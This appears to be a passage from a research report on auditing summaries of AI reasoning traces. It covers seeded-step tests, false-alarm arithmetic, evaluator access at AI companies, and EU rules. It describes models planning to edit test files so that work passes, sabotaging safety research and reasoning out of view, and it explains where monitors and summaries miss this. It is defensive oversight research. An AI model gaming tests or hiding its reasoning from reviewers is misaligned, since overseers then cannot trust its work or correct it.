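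On this basis, a summarizer would need to keep only about 3% of suspicious sentences to break even, which is probably the best argument for using summaries to screen large numbers of runs. The argument depends on the summarizer's omissions being more or less random. If the summarizer always drops rejected ideas, for example, a reviewer could read 2,000 summaries and never learn that a model had considered deception and decided against it.

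### Rare misbehavior and false alarms

The comparison so far counts only hits and leaves out false alarms. When misbehavior is rare, even a careful reviewer will flag more harmless runs than harmful ones, because harmless runs are so much more common. Chen and colleagues use the standard formula to calculate the share of flags that are correct.

Share of flags that are real = (b × hit rate) ÷ (b × hit rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

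Here b is the share of runs that contain misbehavior. The table applies the formula to 10,000 runs, using the 42% hit rate from the example and the 5% false-alarm rate METR chose for its monitors.

| Runs with misbehavior | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 420 | 450 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 42 | 495 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |

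Catching slightly more misbehavior can mean a lot of extra work on false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain misbehavior, and reviewers of raw traces catch 40% of those but also flag 2% of the harmless runs. They would flag 40 real cases and 198 harmless runs. If reviewers of summaries caught 42% and flagged 5% of the harmless runs, they would find two more real cases but raise 297 more false alarms.

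Summaries could raise or lower the false-alarm rate. A summary that says a model considered editing a test file but omits that it decided not to would cause false alarms that the full trace would have prevented. A summary that drops ambiguous remarks would prevent some false alarms, because the reviewer would never see those remarks. But the same omission could hide a real problem, so a low false-alarm rate is reassuring only if the hit rate is also good.

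More sensitive instructions don't solve the problem by themselves. Park and colleagues' most sensitive prompt produced a 90% hit rate and a 50% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a detector checking 10,000 runs, 100 of them bad, would catch 90 of the bad runs but also flag 4,950 harmless ones.

False alarms are also much easier to resolve with the raw trace. If 1 run in 100 contains misbehavior, an outside researcher with only the summaries would have 537 flags and no way to tell which 42 were real.

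## How oversight based on summaries could be audited

Auditors could plant evidence in reasoning traces, then measure how often summaries keep it and how often reviewers notice it when it is kept. The audit would have five steps.

1. Take several hundred realistic traces and place one seeded step in each. In a second copy of each trace, place an ordinary statement at the same point as a control.
2. Summarize both copies with the production summarizer, the one whose output customers or safety staff actually read.
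3. Count how many steps of each kind the summaries keep.
4. Give the same monitors and reviewers the raw traces and the summaries, and examine every run on which the two readings disagree.
5. Repeat the audit whenever the company changes the summarizer.

Researchers have tried parts of this, mostly in other settings. The table shows how far they have got.

| Part of the audit | Closest thing tried | Still a proposal |
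|---|---|---|
| Seeded steps with controls | Fox and colleagues planted single errors in medical notes | Planting suspicious and ordinary statements in reasoning traces to test a summarizer |
| Production summarizer | Anthropic's raters compared its misuse-monitoring summaries with the originals | Doing the same for summaries of reasoning, with results for each kind of content |
| Paired review | METR's monitors read one model's raw traces and another's summaries | Reading the same runs in both forms |
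| Repetition | Vectara reruns its hallucination test on new models | Rerunning an omission test after every change to a summarizer |

### Planting a suspicious step

The easiest way to plant a step is to insert a sentence into an existing trace. For the program-repair example, the auditor would make three copies of one trace and leave the first unchanged. The auditor would add "Editing the test file would be quicker than fixing the program" to the second copy and "Editing the settings file would be quicker than fixing the program" to the third. The two sentences have the same length and position, and the model drops the idea in both copies. If the summaries mention the settings file more often than the test file, the summarizer is most likely omitting the test file because editing it is suspicious. If a summary of the unchanged copy mentions editing the test file, the summarizer hallucinated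 the idea.

The seeded steps should cover everything on a reviewer's list, from plans to cheat to hedges only half a sentence long. Some should sit in the middle of very long traces, where summarizers seem to do worst, and some should be ideas that the model later rejects.

The weakness of splicing a suspicious sentence into a trace is that the rest of the trace doesn't refer to it. If the model had written the sentence itself, its later reasoning might return to cheating or consider whether anyone would check. Auditors can instead give models tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as OpenAI's coding tasks that can be passed only by tampering, and let the models write the suspicious sentence. This is more realistic, but the auditor can't control the wording and must first find the sentence in the raw trace.

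Real incidents are a third source. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that existing tests had missed, suspended access, and built new evaluations from what they learned. The reasoning behind failures like these would make good seeded steps. An auditor would do best to use all three sources and report the results for each separately, because a summarizer that keeps spliced sentences but loses real ones should fail the audit.

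Only the company can feed an altered trace to its production summarizer, so the auditor needs its help.

### Scoring the summaries

A model could do much of the grading when a step is seeded, because it would only have to look for a known sentence rather than judge whether anything important is missing, which models do badly. People should still check a sample, because even the methods that looked for each fact in turn missed most of the omissions in the medical notes in Fox and colleagues' study.

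A plain yes or no would hide too much. The grader could sort each summary into one of four groups:

- Kept. A reader could tell what the model had considered.
- Softened. The summary mentions the idea without the part that made it suspicious, as in "considered simplifying the tests".
- Distorted. The summary reports the idea but gets the outcome wrong, for example by stating that the model edited the file.
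- Lost.

To test for selective omission, the auditor compares the summaries of the two altered copies of each trace. Suppose that, out of 300 traces, the summaries keep both statements in 40, neither in 190, only the ordinary one in 50, and only the suspicious one in 20. The auditor sets aside the first 230 traces because the summarizer kept or dropped both statements. If the summarizer were equally likely to keep either statement, the other 70 would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 20 would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 audits.

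### How many seeded steps are enough

Even if every seeded step survives, the summarizer may still omit steps at a low rate. If the omission rate is p, the chance that all n steps survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the omission rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large.

Upper bound on the omission rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of seeded steps

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If all 300 steps survive, the omission rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 10% if there were only 30 steps. The bound rises quickly if a few steps are lost.

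| Seeded steps | Steps lost | 95% upper bound on the omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The bound covers only the mixture of steps the auditor tested. If the 300 steps include 50 of each of six kinds, and all survive, the bound for any one kind is about 6%. Lowering it to 1% for every kind would take 1,800 steps.

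The steps must also be independent, so each trace should have only one. Some failures affect a whole trace, such as the GPT-5.6 Sol summary that covered only closing remarks. An auditor who put ten steps in each of 30 traces might therefore learn little more from those 300 steps than from 30.

A real summarizer will probably lose far more than 1% of steps, so the auditor will need an estimate rather than a bound. If the summaries keep 180 of 300 steps, the retention rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 54% to 66%. In the earlier break-even example, a summary had to keep about 57% of suspicious sentences to beat the raw trace, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the summaries or the raw trace worked better. The auditor would need roughly 1,100 steps to distinguish 60% from 57%.

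### Why random sampling finds so little

Comparing raw traces with their summaries in a random sample of real runs works for common content but hardly at all for rare content. If 1 run in 1,000 contains a suspicious step, a random sample of 300 runs has about a 74% chance of containing none. An auditor who drew such a sample would learn nothing about whether the summarizer drops suspicious steps.

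By the same rule of three, finding no suspicious steps in 300 raw traces shows that at most about 1% of runs contain one. This is a bound on how often models misbehave, but someone could mistake it for a bound on how often summaries omit misbehavior.

A larger sample soon becomes impractical. The auditor would need to read about 3,000 traces for a 95% chance of finding at least one suspicious step. At an hour per trace, that would take about a year and a half of full-time work. To collect 300 real cases, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 traces.

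A monitor that reads the raw text can narrow the search. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are bad, and the monitor catches 80% of those while flagging 5% of the harmless runs, as METR's monitors did with GPT-5's raw traces. It would flag about 508 runs, 8 of them bad, whereas 508 runs chosen at random would include about 0.5 bad ones on average. The auditor could then check whether the summaries of those 8 runs mention the problem. But the two bad runs the monitor missed may be the subtlest, and a summarizer might well miss the problem in them too. Seeded steps avoid this difficulty because the auditor knows where they are.

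### Reading the same runs twice

The auditor gives reviewers and monitors a mix of seeded and unaltered runs, some as raw traces and some as summaries, to find out how often they notice what a summary keeps. No person should see the same run in both forms, because reading one would help with the other. The auditor also records how long each reading takes, since the main advantage of summaries is that they save time.

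If reviewers of the raw traces catch 55 of 100 seeded steps and reviewers of the summaries catch 50, those totals can still hide important differences between the two sets of reviews.

| | Caught in the summary | Missed in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in the raw trace | 30 | 25 |
| Missed in the raw trace | 20 | 25 |

Raw traces and summaries look almost equally good, but reviewers miss steps on different runs with each. The auditor would open all 45 runs on which the two readings disagree. Of the 25 steps that reviewers caught only in the raw trace, the summaries might have lost 18 and kept 7 in wording that reviewers overlooked. The lost steps call for a better summarizer, and the overlooked ones call for plainer wording. The 20 steps that reviewers caught only in the summary are evidence in favor of summaries, unless the summary made the step look worse than it was.

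Nobody would know about the 25 steps that both groups missed if the auditor hadn't planted them.

### Repeating the audit

An audit result applies only to the version of the summarizer that was tested. The company might later switch to a cheaper model, shorten the summaries, change the content filter or divide traces differently, and any of these could change what the summaries keep. A new reasoning model could matter as much, because it might write its traces in fragments, which summarizers may struggle with. A short test with 30 seeded steps could run every day to catch a sudden large drop in what the summaries keep, and the full audit could run after each planned change.

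Existing tools could do much of the routine work. *Welcome to Docent* describes a tool from the nonprofit research lab Transluce that can summarize, cluster and search agents' transcripts. Each analysis runs as an ordinary script that people can read, edit and run again, according to the documentation, so an auditor could apply the same analysis to each version of a summarizer. The British institute AISI has an open-source tool for similar work, and its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives a step-by-step method. Both tools need the transcripts, so they only help people who already have access.

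EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If a test always used the same seeded steps, though, the company could learn them and tune its summarizer to keep them, perhaps without meaning to. The auditor should keep some steps secret and replace them regularly.

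### Summaries that a reader can check

An audit measures how often a summarizer fails, but a reviewer reading one summary also needs a way to tell whether that summary has failed.

The most familiar way to make a summary auditable is to link it to its source. Relativity, which makes software for lawyers, puts citations in its summaries of legal transcripts, and clicking one opens the cited passage. Anthropic's misuse reports also cite the interactions they are based on. For summaries of reasoning, short quotations would be even better. A simple program can confirm that a quotation appears in the reasoning trace, and quoting keeps the model's own wording, whereas a paraphrase might change "fudge" to "simplify".

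If every sentence in a summary cites the part of the trace it came from, reviewers can check what it says, and software can list the uncited parts of the trace to show what the summary may have omitted. The GPT-5.6 Sol summary would have left nearly all of its trace uncited, so a reviewer could have seen at once that something was wrong. This proposed check would work less well for a single sentence omitted from a passage that the summary otherwise covers.

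A company can also instruct the summarizer to report anything suspicious first, in a separate field, and to write "nothing found" if there is nothing to report. The clinical experiments are good evidence that instructions about what to keep can work. If the summarizer left out something suspicious, "nothing found" would be a false statement that a checker could catch, rather than a silent omission. The drawback is more false alarms, as Park and colleagues found with their most sensitive prompt.

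When the summarizer withholds hazardous detail, it should leave a marker with a general description, such as "withheld: how to obtain a controlled chemical". Anthropic already labels some redacted reasoning, though without a description. Adding one would resolve most of the conflict between what a customer should see and what a reviewer needs.

A second summarizer could catch suspicious steps that the first one leaves out. If each independently lost 20% of these steps, both would lose the same step 4% of the time. But two summarizers that both leave out rejected ideas would lose the same steps, and the joint rate could be close to 20%. The seeded test can measure the joint rate. If the second summarizer came from another company, its errors would probably be more independent, but it would have to read the raw text, and companies may object to sharing it. OpenAI asked METR to use only OpenAI's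 models to monitor GPT-5's raw reasoning.

None of these designs works if the raw text has been deleted. A company that promises not to keep customers' data can still keep the traces from the audit's own runs, which need not contain any. For other runs, it could store a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. If the customer still had the encrypted copy of the text, the company could later decrypt it and show that it matched the fingerprint.

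### Who could carry out an audit

A company's own staff could start auditing its summaries immediately because they have the reasoning traces, the summarizer and its instructions. But outsiders would have to take the result on trust.

METR is well placed to audit summary-based oversight at Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices and can publish without its veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, but METR can disclose that it did so and whether the redacted material mattered to the findings. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A finding that summaries keep, for example,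 82% of planted plans to cheat would give rivals almost no help, so METR ought to be able to publish it even if the summarizer's instructions stay secret.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, as assessors. Their announced questions are about models and monitoring rather than the summaries that customers see, though some are closely related to those summaries.

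Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether "reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will get samples of the model's runs and the monitoring records for them, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Comparing the samples with their records would resemble a paired review, with the monitor's record in place of the summary.

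Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can see raw chains of thought from a handful of models and a large number of past transcripts, among other things. They can request more, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

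The publication rules differ by assessor. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

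These terms are still better than the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. As recently as June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Critics think OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For an audit of summaries, the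 messages matter less than the summarizer, its instructions and a record of when they changed. But conversations with staff would help, because an employee might mention a second filter that the auditor didn't know to ask about.

An auditor with access to several companies could compare their summarizers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), all four participating companies provided raw chains of thought. If each company also ran its summarizer on an agreed set of seeded traces, METR could publish the retention rates side by side.

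Evaluators in Europe have something closer to a rule, a code of practice for general-purpose AI published by the European Commission (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, with a later date for older models.

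Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model on the market and to its chains of thought, "if available". They also agree not to train on the evaluators' test runs without permission, which would help keep seeded steps secret. Their disclosure procedures can't let them delay publication by more than 30 business days, barring exceptional cases. Outside evaluators who test a model before release should also get its chains of thought where appropriate, and usually at least 20 business days for testing. Both duties lapse if the company can show that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process.

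The code's glossary doesn't define "chains of thought", so a company could argue that a summary is enough. Elsewhere, the drafters ask companies to monitor things that outsiders can't see, and give "hidden chains-of-thought" as an example. This suggests that they meant the raw text, but it doesn't settle the question.

For each relevant evaluation, the code requires a company to send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If 1 run in 100 contained misbehavior, five samples would have about a 5% chance of including such a run. The company must also send any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the office can ask for a larger random sample. The office could also ask for seeded results, but the sampling rule doesn't require companies to produce them.

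### What an audit would miss

Steps that an auditor plants in the reasoning to test the summarizer may be easier to spot than real ones. An auditor who writes "I could edit the test file so that it always passes" has stated the plan more clearly than a model that writes "tests just check the last line, hm". The summarizer would then look better than it is. A planted sentence could also seem so out of place that the summarizer drops it as noise, which would make the summarizer look worse than it is.

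Researchers who test models also worry that the models can tell a test from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, where they put models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. An auditor could run a similar check on the seeded steps by mixing each one with nine real sentences from the same trace and asking a separate model to pick out the seeded one. If the model succeeded much more often than the 10% expected by chance, the steps would need rewriting.

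The audit also covers only problems that someone thought to plant. Showing that summaries lose at most 1% of plans to cheat is no evidence about how they handle a kind of misbehavior that nobody has seen yet, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that new kinds do appear.

An audit of summaries cannot detect reasoning that the model never wrote down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish tests of how monitorable their models are. Those tests would have to accompany an audit of summaries, because the chance that a reviewer learns of a problem is a product of three numbers.

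chance the model writes it down × chance the summary keeps it × chance the reviewer notices it

When a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time. Suppose summaries kept 95% of those mentions and reviewers noticed 70% of the ones kept. Reviewers would then learn about the hint in about 16.6% of cases. Summaries that kept every mention would raise that only to 17.5%.
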